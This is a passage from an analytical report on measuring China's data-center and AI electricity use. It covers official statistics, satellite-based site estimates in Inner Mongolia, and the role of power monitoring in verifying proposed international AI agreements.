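The load has risen since then. In the table, the May figures come from The Beijing News' *互联网数据服务业用电同比增超四成* (2026), the July figures from China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026), and the October and ten-month figures from the NEA's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Consumption | Growth from a year earlier | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
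| January–June | 49.4 TWh | 44% | 11.4 GW |
| May | 9.05 TWh | 45.4% | 12.2 GW |
| July | 9.9 TWh | 40.1% | 13.3 GW |
| October | 9.9 TWh | 34.7% | 13.3 GW |
| January–October | 89.2 TWh | 40.8% | 12.2 GW |

August and September must have averaged about 10 TWh each, so consumption has been nearly flat since July. The computing load may still have grown, because cooling takes less electricity in October than in July and a rising computing load could have offset that drop. October 2025 was unusually hot in eastern and central China, which makes this October's growth look a little weaker. Even 34.7% is faster than the 24.4% growth that *Electricity consumption increase due to internet data services surge* (Zheng, 2024) reported for the first nine months of 2024.

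### Which data centers the category leaves out

"Internet data services" refers to a type of business rather than a building. It is class 6450 in the National Bureau of Statistics' list of industries and covers services such as big-data processing, cloud storage, cloud computing and blockchain. Telecom operators, search engines, online games and internet platforms have separate classes.

China's classification standard, *国民经济行业分类* (2017), assigns organizations to these classes by their principal activity, normally the one that adds the most value. Anything an organization does only for its own use is an "ancillary activity" and doesn't affect its class. A company that rents out cloud servers therefore belongs in class 6450. A telecom operator's data center could count as telecommunications, a bank's as banking, and a search company's training cluster as internet search.

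Such sites can enter the category as separate units, because part of a company can count as one if it works at one location, mainly does one thing and has its own accounts. If a search company moved its data centers into a cloud subsidiary, recorded electricity use for Internet data services could rise even if the data centers drew no more power. The standard classifies businesses, not electricity meters, so a grid company has to decide which code each customer gets, and two identical training clusters could end up in different categories. On paper, the bitcoin mine in Fuzhou that officials passed off as a cloud computing business would have belonged under Internet data services.

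Ireland's metered series avoids most of these problems because it covers data centers whatever the owner's industry. The Irish Central Statistics Office reported that data centers used 7,663 GWh in 2025, 10% more than in 2024.

The telecom operators' large sites can explain only part of the missing electricity. China Telecom, which describes itself as the country's largest data center provider, has more than 500,000 server racks, according to GSMA's *China Telecom*. *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）*, a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, estimates that China's 8.1 million racks used 150 TWh in 2023, an average of 2.1 kW each. At that rate, China Telecom's racks would use about 9 TWh a year. The other two big state operators, China Mobile and China Unicom, should each have fewer racks, so all three together would use less than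 about 28 TWh.

### Two official totals for 2025

The best evidence of how much the category omits is the NEA's own total for all of China's computing centers. In May 2026, the NEA said they had used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption (廖, 2026, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*).

The growth rates in the monthly releases give a comparable figure for internet data services. If 89.2 TWh was an increase of 40.8%, the category used about 63 TWh in the first ten months of 2025. The same calculation gives 7.35 TWh for October 2025, and if November and December were similar, the whole year came to about 78 TWh. So the monthly category contained less than half of the electricity that the NEA attributes to computing centers:

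78 ÷ 170 ≈ 46%

The gap of 92 TWh is unlikely to result from falsification, because the same agency published both figures for the same year and would not have announced the larger one if it wanted to hide the industry's size. If the rack calculation is roughly right, the telecom operators account for less than a third of the gap. Most of the rest is probably electricity that internet companies, banks, government bodies and others use in their own data centers.

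Confusing the two measures leads to large errors. At a press conference in October, the NEA forecast that computing would use 800 TWh in 2030 (孙 and 杨, 2026, *十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上*). That is 4.7 times the 2025 figure of 170 TWh. An analyst who started from the monthly series would instead calculate tenfold growth and might conclude that China was planning an enormous secret buildout.

### Outside estimates

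Other organizations' figures vary widely. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) collects several, including the IEA's 100 TWh for 2024. Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025) gives 140 TWh for the same year, but also quotes a BloombergNEF forecast of 400 TWh in 2035, "around four times" the 2024 level, which implies about 100 TWh for 2024. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, said that the official category's 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026 was close to its total for all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at roughly 50 TWh or slightly more.

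The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated that data centers used about 124 TWh in 2025, or 1.2% of China's electricity demand (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, 2026). Another consultancy, Wood Mackenzie, expects them to use 774 TWh in 2030, nearly four times the current level (China Daily, *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030*, 2026). That implies about 200 TWh now. The oldest estimate in the table is from a report by the Chinese Institute of Electronics (中国电子学会), *中国数据中心可再生能源应用发展报告（2020）* (2020).

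| Year | Electricity use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60–70 TWh | Chinese Institute of Electronics |
| 2020 | 200 TWh | A China Daily report that the State Council posted (Ye) |
| 2022 | 77 TWh | Chinese government (Ye) |
| 2023 | 150 TWh | CAICT |
| 2024 | about 50 TWh | NEA, internet data services only |
| 2024 | 100 TWh | IEA (Ye) |
| 2024 | 140 TWh | Caixin |
| 2025 | about 78 TWh | NEA, internet data services only |
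| 2025 | 124 TWh | Rystad |
| 2025 | 170 TWh | NEA, all computing centers |
| 2025 or 2026 | about 200 TWh | Wood Mackenzie |

These rows can't be read as a history of one industry, because consumption would then have tripled in 2020, fallen by more than half over the next two years and doubled in 2023. CAICT's 150 TWh is also hard to reconcile with the NEA's 170 TWh two years later, because total growth would have been only 13% while internet data services nearly doubled.

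Much of the disagreement comes from analysts' methods. Wang and colleagues distinguish bottom-up estimates, which multiply the number of servers or racks by assumptions about each one, from top-down estimates, which start from meters, bills or surveys. In bottom-up estimates, assumed server utilization can range from less than 10% to nearly 100%, and assumed PUE from about 1.1 at the largest sites to more than 2 at small ones. Worldwide estimates for 2020 ranged from 196 to 1,200 TWh, so China's figures are not unusually inconsistent.

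An estimate like CAICT's 150 TWh can be very sensitive to how much power each rack is assumed to draw. Chinese statistics count racks in standard units of 2.5 kW. At the national average PUE of 1.48 that Ye reports, 150 TWh implies that the equipment in 8.1 million racks drew an average of 57% of that rating. If it drew 40%, the total would be 105 TWh. An outsider would have trouble telling which total was right.

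Top-down figures avoid these assumptions, but they miss data centers that share a meter with an office or factory, and they depend on each customer being in the right category.

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between the monthly series and the outside estimates. If internet data services made up 46% of computing-center electricity in 2024, as they did in 2025, their 50 TWh would correspond to about 109 TWh for all computing centers. That would explain the whole difference from the IEA's 100 TWh and about two-thirds of the difference from Caixin's 140 TWh. For 2025, Rystad's estimate is 27% below the NEA's broader total and Wood Mackenzie's current level is about 18% above it, which is an ordinary amount of disagreement for this kind of estimate.

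The forecasts for 2030 are much further apart. Rystad expects 289 TWh and the NEA 800 TWh, though Rystad counts only projects that companies have announced and says more are likely to follow.

### How much of this electricity AI uses

None of these totals separates AI from ordinary web hosting and storage, but the China Electricity Council attributes the growth in internet data services largely to AI. According to *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重”* (2026), a report from Chinese state television, China had 2.45 million petaflops (10^15 operations a second) of AI computing capacity at the end of July. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually do, China's capacity equals that of about 2.5 million H100s. Under the earlier assumptions about servers, networking and cooling, those chips would need 4.3 to 5.0 GW of facility power at full load.

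Rystad's figures imply a much larger AI load. It expects China to have 40 GW of data centers by the end of 2026, with 39% of that capacity, or nearly 16 GW, used for AI and other high-performance computing. Some of that space is probably still empty, and 5 GW is too low because most Chinese AI chips do less computation per watt than an H100. Even so, the published evidence leaves the size of China's AI load uncertain by a factor of about three, and the share used for training is uncertain too.

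### A 220 MW site in the statistics

Suppose that a company opened an undeclared site at the start of 2026 that drew a steady 220 MW, about as much as the Fuzhou mine. In the first half of the year it would have used

0.22 GW × 4,344 hours ≈ 0.96 TWh

That is 0.02% of China's total consumption of nearly 5,100 TWh. Ordinary forecast errors are far larger. In July, the China Electricity Council expected consumption to grow by 5% to 6% in 2026, but growth over the first ten months was only 3.7%, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026). At 5%, the ten-month total would have been about 112 TWh higher, a difference of more than internet data services used in that time. Weather also affects the total. Households used 7.4 TWh less in October 2026 than in the hot October of 2025, a drop equal to the monthly consumption of 45 sites running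 at 220 MW.

In the narrower category, the site would be 2% of the half-year total if the grid company had given it the right code. Without the site, the category would have grown by 41% instead of 44%. Nobody can predict the growth rate closely enough to notice that difference, since the rate fell by more than ten percentage points between May and October.

The 60 MW training cluster in the earlier examples might not change the official monthly figure for internet data services. The NEA publishes that figure to the nearest 0.1 TWh, so the true average load in October could be up to 67 MW higher or lower than the figure implies.

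Local figures would be much more useful. Data centers in Gui'an New Area, a hub in the southwestern province of Guizhou, used 3.367 TWh from January to October, 41% more than a year earlier, according to another state television report, 央视新闻's *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026). This is an average of about 460 MW. If the 220 MW site had opened there in January without being announced, and local statisticians had counted its electricity use, growth would have been 109%.

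Over 85% of China's AI computing capacity is in eight national computing hubs and three other designated zones, so monthly electricity figures for each would cover most of the declared industry. State television reported Gui'an's figure as good news about the digital economy, along with 23% growth in internet data services in Jiangsu in October. Such figures are useful when they appear, but an analyst can infer nothing from their absence, because a local government that wanted to avoid drawing attention to a site could stop announcing them.

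Site-level figures exist but are confidential. The bureau's energy reporting rules, *能源统计报表制度* (2024), include a separate form for large energy users outside industry. Article 28 of China's Statistics Law, quoted in *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), prohibits anyone from disclosing survey data that would identify a respondent, or using the data for anything other than statistics. American law places similar restrictions on the EIA's planned survey of data centers, so state ownership of the grid makes little difference to whether outsiders can see site-level figures.

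### What the grid companies know

A state-owned grid should make it easier for the government itself to track data centers, because State Grid and China Southern Power Grid could ask every new customer in their territories the same questions. Wang and colleagues agree that this structure favors standardized registration, but write that China has implemented few such systems.

They blame the way China approves data centers. The National Development and Reform Commission (the national planning agency), the industry ministry and regional communications administrations all oversee new projects, but the grid companies often have no part in early planning. Approval frequently comes before anyone has planned the power supply. A grid company gets involved only when the customer asks for a connection, and it has to rely on the customer's stated power needs. It may not learn how many racks the building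 will hold or how the operator will cool them.

A customer's own figure for its power demand is a weak basis for estimating a site's size. In Texas, connected data centers were drawing only about half of the power requested for them. A Chinese grid company can correct the figure from meter readings, but only once the site is operating. If the customer also misdescribes its business, the readings go into the wrong category.

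Wang and colleagues offer no survey or worked case to show how often grid companies are left out, so their account is best read as informed opinion from researchers in Beijing. It is plausible, since a company can plan a building and order servers without the grid company's help. But grid companies do know a fair amount about their customers. State Grid's Sichuan company named 26 suspected bitcoin mines soon after the province ordered a search. China Southern Power Grid calculated that the supply chain for electric cars accounted for 34.1% of the growth in its region's electricity use this year, which requires a fairly detailed classification of its customers.

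Other parts of the government also have information about individual sites. The industry ministry's inspection manual, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), gives inspectors a method for calculating a data center's PUE from measurements. The NEA said in May that China had built 42 clusters with around 10,000 AI chips or more, which means that someone is keeping a count. If its chips matched the H100, a 10,000-chip cluster could finish the 10^26 run in about 290 days. The central government's problem may therefore be more that records are split among agencies than that they are lacking.

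New energy rules could improve the records or distort them. Dialogue Earth's *China includes AI and computing infrastructure in latest energy plans* reports that computing infrastructure will face mandatory limits on energy consumption. Officials will need to know each site's consumption to enforce these limits, but operators close to the limit will have a reason to underreport it. Wang and colleagues warn that regulatory pressure may lead some operators to do so. A grid company's meter would be a good check on such reports, unless the site generates some of its own power.

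Wang and colleagues expect oversight to be fragmented in the United States and much of Europe because many independent grid operators there follow different rules. But they find that utilities in these countries generally know about large, dedicated data centers and mainly have trouble with small ones inside other buildings. For a training cluster of 50 MW or more, an American utility may therefore know as much as State Grid does, and possibly more where state law requires customers to describe their projects early, as in Texas. Within Europe, the Netherlands has strict zoning and mandatory requirements for data centers, while many other EU countries have nothing comparable.

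Wang and colleagues base their suggested remedies on this difference. Where there are many operators, they recommend rewarding companies that volunteer information, for instance with cheaper green electricity or a certificate. For China, they want registration to be part of every application for a grid connection. Each record would include the site's rated IT power, cooling system, number of racks, floor area and whether the data center has its own building, and would link directly to its meter readings. The European Union's reporting system has no such link, so nobody can readily check operators' annual totals against a meter.

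Such a register would solve most of the classification problems in the monthly series, because a telecom operator's data center and a bank's would both count as data centers. It would also give the grid company a rated IT power to compare with the load it measures. It would work less well if a customer registered a training cluster as a factory. The grid company would then have to inspect the site or detect the false registration from the load, using classifiers whose accuracy on real customers is still largely unknown.

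## AI data centers in Inner Mongolia

Outsiders have measured several large data centers in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China with cheap electricity and a cold climate. They relied on satellite photographs, local government notices and estimates of chip sales. They had no meter readings, and China's published electricity statistics do not identify individual sites.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

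The best-documented of these sites is Huawei's data center in Horinger New Area, near the regional capital, Hohhot. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) reconstructed the site's growth for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Epoch AI's database entry *Huawei Horinger* gives the date of each step.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space, and the North zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. The table covers the West and South zones.

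| Date | Step | Evidence | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing starts | Official ceremony, cleared land | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | Finished exterior, turning fans | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Building 1 still running | Water vapor above cooling towers | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | Finished exterior, turning fans, parked cars | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | Finished exterior, turning fans | 170 MW |
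| December 2026 | Building 2 running (forecast) | Local government notice in September, plus three months | 216 MW |
| February 2028 | Building 6 running (forecast) | Construction times of earlier buildings, reported chip capacity | 351 MW |

A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears as colored ghost images. Vapor appears when moist air from a working cooling tower condenses. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but no vapor was visible above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully running. For Zhangbei, in neighboring Hebei province, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* uses snow as evidence. In December 2025, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers but not others. This suggested that the snow-covered chillers were idle and that warm air from the others had melted their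 snow.

Ordinary photographs can sometimes show whether cooling equipment is running, which SatVu advertises as a strength of its thermal images. But a photograph of a turning fan does not show how much heat the building is producing.

The 170 MW does not come from photographs alone. From the cooling equipment, Cottier and Bye estimated that the four finished buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI multiplies such capacities by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across Horinger New Area:

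286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

This agrees with the December forecast for the same four buildings. Without that adjustment, the three buildings already running would have about 224 MW instead of 170 MW. The occupancy rate is for the whole area, not Huawei's buildings specifically, and satellite images cannot confirm it. Local officials also have a reason to report high occupancy, because the central government has repeatedly warned them against wasteful overbuilding, according to the consultancy Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). If only half the racks were in use, the three buildings would draw about 112 MW at most.

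The forecasts rely most on official statements. Images from June and August showed Building 2 nearly finished, but its completion date comes from a local government announcement of a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Epoch AI then allowed three months for installing servers. The forecast for Building 6 depends on a report that the building can hold 100,000 AI chips. According to another report, which Epoch AI calls unconfirmed, the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

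No outsider has seen the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their numbers from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They estimate about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100 (the match with the occupancy rate is a coincidence). The total is therefore 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

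At 40% utilization, 81,000 H100-equivalents could finish the 10^26 run in about 36 days, or in 21 to 81 days across the confidence interval. Even the low estimate is enough for a run of that size if the buildings can work together, but this does not establish that anyone is doing one there. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and Epoch AI cautions that a data center can divide its capacity among many jobs and users.

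### Enclosed substations

Substations gave a good estimate of the grid supply to Colossus 1 in Memphis, but none of the dated steps at Horinger depends on one. Many Chinese substations are enclosed in buildings, so an analyst sees only a roof and the outgoing cables and cannot count or measure the transformers.

The cables are a poor guide to the load. A three-phase power line carries at most

power = √3 × voltage × current

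which is about 380 MW for a 220-kilovolt line at 1,000 amperes. The same line could supply a 60 MW cluster or one five times as large. In the Urals, Reeves also knew which generators served the enrichment plant. A data center on a large regional grid has no generators that serve it alone, unless it builds its own.

An enclosed substation can still help date a site. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw transmission lines attached to a large substation at Zhangbei and new chillers at three buildings. It concluded that those buildings were probably running.

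A substation is also a less specific sign when it serves a whole industrial park. Zhao, Fan and Han report in *Cover Story*, a Caixin article, that a conventional substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build, while a large computing center takes 8 to 24 months. If a grid company waited for each customer, the substation would be too late, so the company has good reason to build before it knows who the tenants will be. In Gui'an, the power authorities built a 500-kilovolt substation to double the capacity of the area's grid, so its size is weak evidence about any one data center there.

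### The grid company and local governments

Horinger and Ulanqab, a city about 350 km northwest of Beijing, are both on the western Inner Mongolian grid. That grid belongs to Inner Mongolia Power Group, which the regional government owns outright, according to *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The company supplies more than 14 million people. State Grid runs the network in the region's east.

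Huxiu argues that this ownership explains why data centers have clustered in the west. Of the 42 AI computing projects that Inner Mongolia added in the first half of 2026, 37 were in Ulanqab, Horinger and Baotou, all on the regional company's grid. The argument is plausible, but the effect of ownership is hard to separate from other causes, since Ulanqab is also two hours from Beijing by train and has attracted data centers since 2013.

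The regional government is trying to attract data centers, and it also owns the grid company that reads the meters. The company's figures would therefore not be an independent check on the government's claims, although there is no evidence in Inner Mongolia of false reporting like that at the Fuzhou bitcoin mine.

Some of the electricity also bypasses the public grid. In a "green power direct connection", a wind or solar plant supplies one customer over a dedicated line. Huxiu reports that this power costs 0.28 yuan per kWh, compared with about 0.35 yuan through the grid company. At those prices, a 1 GW data center running at 80% of capacity would save nearly 500 million yuan a year. Centrin Data's site in Ulanqab combines 300 MW of wind and solar power with batteries, and uses 848 GWh a year of that power itself, according to Zhao and colleagues. This averages 97 MW, which might not appear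 in the grid company's sales. The power plant is still visible in satellite images, however, like the gas turbines in Memphis.

Local governments publish more about construction than about electricity use. Ulanqab, for example, publishes running totals of companies, projects, racks and computing capacity. Approvals for individual projects are also useful. A third-party list of them shows more than ten companies planning to build in the city, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. In April, Alibaba filed a change to its plans for a 2.45 billion yuan expansion there.

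Tenders are another possible source of evidence, because Chinese law generally requires open bidding for large public infrastructure projects, and a new public substation may therefore leave a procurement notice. The notice would describe the equipment, not the eventual customers. A private developer may not need to publish one. Envision Group, a green technology company, planned its own substation for its campus in Ulanqab, according to Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus*.

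Some nearby cities have released figures for the electricity used by all their data centers. Zhao and colleagues report that data centers take nearly 30% of the electricity in Zhangjiakou, the Hebei city that includes Zhangbei. Converting that share to megawatts requires the city's total consumption. For Datong, in Shanxi province, they put data center use at 26.2% of the local grid's load and more than 6 TWh in 2025, which implies a total of about 23 TWh for the city. If Zhangjiakou's total were the same, its data centers would average almost 800 MW, of which Alibaba's site might account for a fifth.

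A large new cluster would stand out in figures like these, as it would in Gui'an. Datong's computing industry used roughly 40% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The increase was about 1.7 TWh, or 200 MW on average, which is close to what Horinger's three running buildings would draw at full load.

### From megawatts to computing capacity

An analyst who knows a site's IT power still has to estimate how much computing it supports:

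H100-equivalents = IT power × H100-equivalents per MW

The second factor depends mainly on the chips. For comparison with Horinger and Zhangbei, the table adds a site in Ulanqab run by the Chinese data center company VNET (from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*) and a site in Nebraska (from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*). It also includes Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now estimates at 1,246 MW, more than New Carlisle.

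| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 (assumed) | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B (assumed) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C (assumed) | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Google Omaha | Several generations of Google's TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia GPUs | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

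Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same IT power, but Horinger has 2.5 times the computing capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules. The chip does 8-bit arithmetic only about 15% as fast as an H100, but its fast memory makes it better at running trained models than this ratio suggests.

Suppose an analyst had measured Horinger's 170 MW correctly but did not know whose chips were inside. Using the ratios from the other sites would give these results:

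| Ratio taken from | Estimate for 170 MW |
|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 H100-equivalents |
| VNET Ulanqab | 95,000 |
| Google Omaha | 143,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 201,000 |

The highest estimate is more than six times the lowest. That range is much wider than the usual error in estimating IT power from cooling equipment, so learning the chip type would often improve the estimate more than measuring the power better. Estimates still differ somewhat when the chip is the same. The ratio for VNET's site is 17% higher than Horinger's, partly because Horinger has some older chips and probably also because Epoch AI made different assumptions about the servers.

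Newer chips provide more computing capacity for the same power, as Google's Omaha site shows. Each building there has 79 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and that the third, which opened in mid-2026, has 111,000. It expects a fifth building to have about 401,000 in 2028. Replacing the chips in an old building might therefore multiply its computing capacity without a larger grid connection, although the new chips could need different cooling equipment.

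Epoch AI normally infers the chip type from what the owner has bought. This works for Huawei, which makes its own chips, but is less reliable at VNET's site because VNET rents space to other companies. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, owns and uses the chips there, but labels this "speculative". The guess is reasonable because, according to the SemiAnalysis report *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), ByteDance rents nearly all of its Chinese capacity and occupies about a fifth of the country's data center space. If the tenant had installed chips like those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 262,000 H100-equivalents instead of 123,000.

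Ulanqab's own figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's site. At the end of June 2026, the city reported 165,000 petaflops of operating computing capacity, more than 90% of it for AI. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the AI capacity equals 150,000 to 167,000 H100s, and by Epoch AI's estimate VNET's site alone would account for at least three-quarters of it. That share seems high, because Huawei, Alibaba and others also have data centers in the city. Either Epoch AI's estimate is too high or the city's count is incomplete, and it is hard to say which without knowing the chip type.

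### Gigawatt-scale plans in Ulanqab

Companies have announced far more capacity in Ulanqab than they have built. By the end of June, the city had signed agreements with 68 companies for 89 projects totaling more than 10 GW of IT load.

| Project | Plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| VNET | 700 MW by September 2027, in Epoch AI's projection | 221 MW in four buildings |
| Envision | 2 GW | First building opened in August 2026, by the company's account |
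| GDS, another data center company | A gigawatt-scale campus, over 30 billion yuan in five years | Agreement signed in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | About 1 GW, partly rented | Local job advertisements |

The VNET estimate has the best evidence, but Epoch AI still assumed that each building started running three months after construction finished. At Horinger, it had turning fans as evidence of operation. The latest high-resolution image in its VNET entry dates from May 2026. Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely complete 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, so Epoch AI could miss substantial construction in six months without an image.

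Envision opened its campus on August 6, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The campus has a planned total of 2 GW, but its opening does not show that this much equipment was running. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) gives the building's floor area as 120,000 square meters and reports that Envision calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility.

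Three months later, Cottier and Bye wrote that only VNET's site in Ulanqab and another Huawei campus, in the eastern city of Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's computing capacity. They had searched the main Chinese hubs broadly and examined several leading candidates in detail. If they were right, Envision's new building had less computing capacity in service than Horinger, regardless of its floor area.

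Bloomberg's account of DeepSeek's plan relies on unnamed sources, who said the company would build some of the capacity itself, rent the rest, and have at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek did not comment, but its job advertisements support the account. In April, it advertised for data center managers and engineers in Ulanqab, and a later advertisement mentioned building a gigawatt-scale campus. The city's big data bureau also lists DeepSeek among companies with model-training projects there. Huxiu concludes that DeepSeek was already using other companies' data centers in the city, which is likely. However, none of this is evidence that a gigawatt of capacity is under construction.

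Chip supply also suggests that the 10 GW total is a long way off. At Horinger's average of about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip, 10 GW would take 6.7 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips to all customers by the end of March 2026. Newer chips and higher production will change the calculation, but for now there are too few 910Cs to fill most of the signed capacity.

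Trivium China reports that planned computing investment across Inner Mongolia totals 731.1 billion yuan, of which projects already in operation account for only 7.46%. An analyst who counted the plans as existing clusters would overestimate capacity many times over, as with the connection requests in Texas.

### Coverage of China and the United States

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all American, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. It now covers 99 sites and an estimated 46%.

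Epoch AI's data covers China much less thoroughly than the United States. In Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of that data, three of the 86 sites (3.5%) were in China. The current database has 15 sites in Texas. China had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 and the United States about 70%, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, which also draws on Epoch AI's data.

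Coverage is similar when measured by computing capacity. Horinger, VNET's Ulanqab site and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of the roughly 2.5 million implied by the national figure on Chinese state television. Adding Wuhu would probably raise the share to 13% or 14%. The comparison is rough because the national figure may use a different measure of performance, but coverage is clearly far below the worldwide 46%.

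Limited access to documents is one cause of this. At Omaha, Epoch AI could compare its cooling estimate with an air permit, but at Horinger it had a completion notice and an occupancy rate for the whole area. Everlyn and colleagues add that ByteDance does not publish accounts as a listed American company does, several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. The size of Chinese sites is not the explanation, because Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

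How much is known about Chinese data centers also depends on the effort put into tracking them. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000, with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, and identify tenants building by building. Their subscribers can therefore see much more than readers of free databases. But many of those facilities do ordinary computing, and published estimates of China's total data center capacity still differ by a factor of 15.

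Cottier and Bye's search makes it less likely that another site much larger than Horinger is running unnoticed in one of the main hubs. It is weaker evidence about smaller sites or sites outside the hubs. Epoch AI finds data centers below 100 MW harder to discover in any country, and the 60 MW cluster in the earlier examples is well under that size.

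## Power monitoring in proposed AI agreements

Inspectors enforcing an international limit on AI training would have to cover the small data centers that Epoch AI can leave out of its database, because a country that broke the limit would prefer sites that outsiders overlook. No agreement sets such a limit yet, but researchers have published several detailed proposals for verifying one.

Most proposed AI agreements concentrate on computing hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, gives the usual reasons: frontier training needs huge amounts of computing power, and chips and data centers are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Monitoring electricity use could help inspectors with several tasks that require very different kinds of access. It could help them find data centers that a country has not declared. At declared sites, it could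 help them check the number of chips, what the chips are doing, or whether they are switched off.

### The access each proposal assumes

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) made an early case for power monitoring in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They count it among "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a country can use without the other side's consent. A government could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. It would then estimate the number of computing operations at a site from its energy use. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse data may reveal only large violations.

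One precedent cited for power monitoring is the work of economists who compared China's growth figures with its energy use. That work is not very encouraging, since total electricity use can reveal a large exaggeration of growth but not a small one. The CIA's estimate of the power supply to a Soviet enrichment plant is a closer precedent, although the agency already knew where the plant was.

Later proposals assume more cooperation.

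| Proposal | Use of power data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Finding undeclared data centers and estimating their size | Espionage or the verifier's own devices |
| Scher and Thiergart | Searching for undeclared sites; checking chip counts and shutdowns at declared ones | Intelligence work for the search, cooperation for the checks |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Checking how declared chips are used | Meters inside declared data centers |
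| Harack and colleagues | Seeing the broad shape of a country's power investments | None for the overview, cooperation for details |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | Narrowing down a list of suspected sites | The utility's cooperation |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread a training run over many data centers with little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, an agreement has to cover small sites as well as large ones. They think unilateral methods can make it risky for a country to leave sites out of its declaration, but can't reliably show what a rival's chips are computing. They want special equipment in data centers for that, which they expect to take a few years of serious effort.

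*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and finds that five include power monitoring to detect hidden computing capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is one of the three that do not. It relies mainly on chip records, staff and intelligence agencies to find undeclared clusters, supplemented by satellite images and inspections. It omits power monitoring partly because electricity has so many other uses. Generating a lot of power takes a large plant, but tracing the plant's output to every customer may be hard.

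### Checking declared data centers

Power data are more useful once inspectors are allowed into a building. Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting", in which inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with the meter reading. If the reading is higher, the site might have undeclared chips.

Suppose a company declares 8,000 H100s. Its servers will draw 10.2 MW if they reach their rated power, but about 8.4 MW if they peak 18% below it, as the server tested at Brookhaven did. Inspectors who expected 8.4 MW and measured 10.2 MW could not tell whether the servers were working harder than expected or the company had hidden about 1,700 more H100s. Scher and Thiergart warn that the comparison is also difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI and ordinary computing.

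*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more ambitious check, "compute accounting", which asks whether declared work explains all the computing that took place. In principle, inspectors could estimate the total from power readings:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

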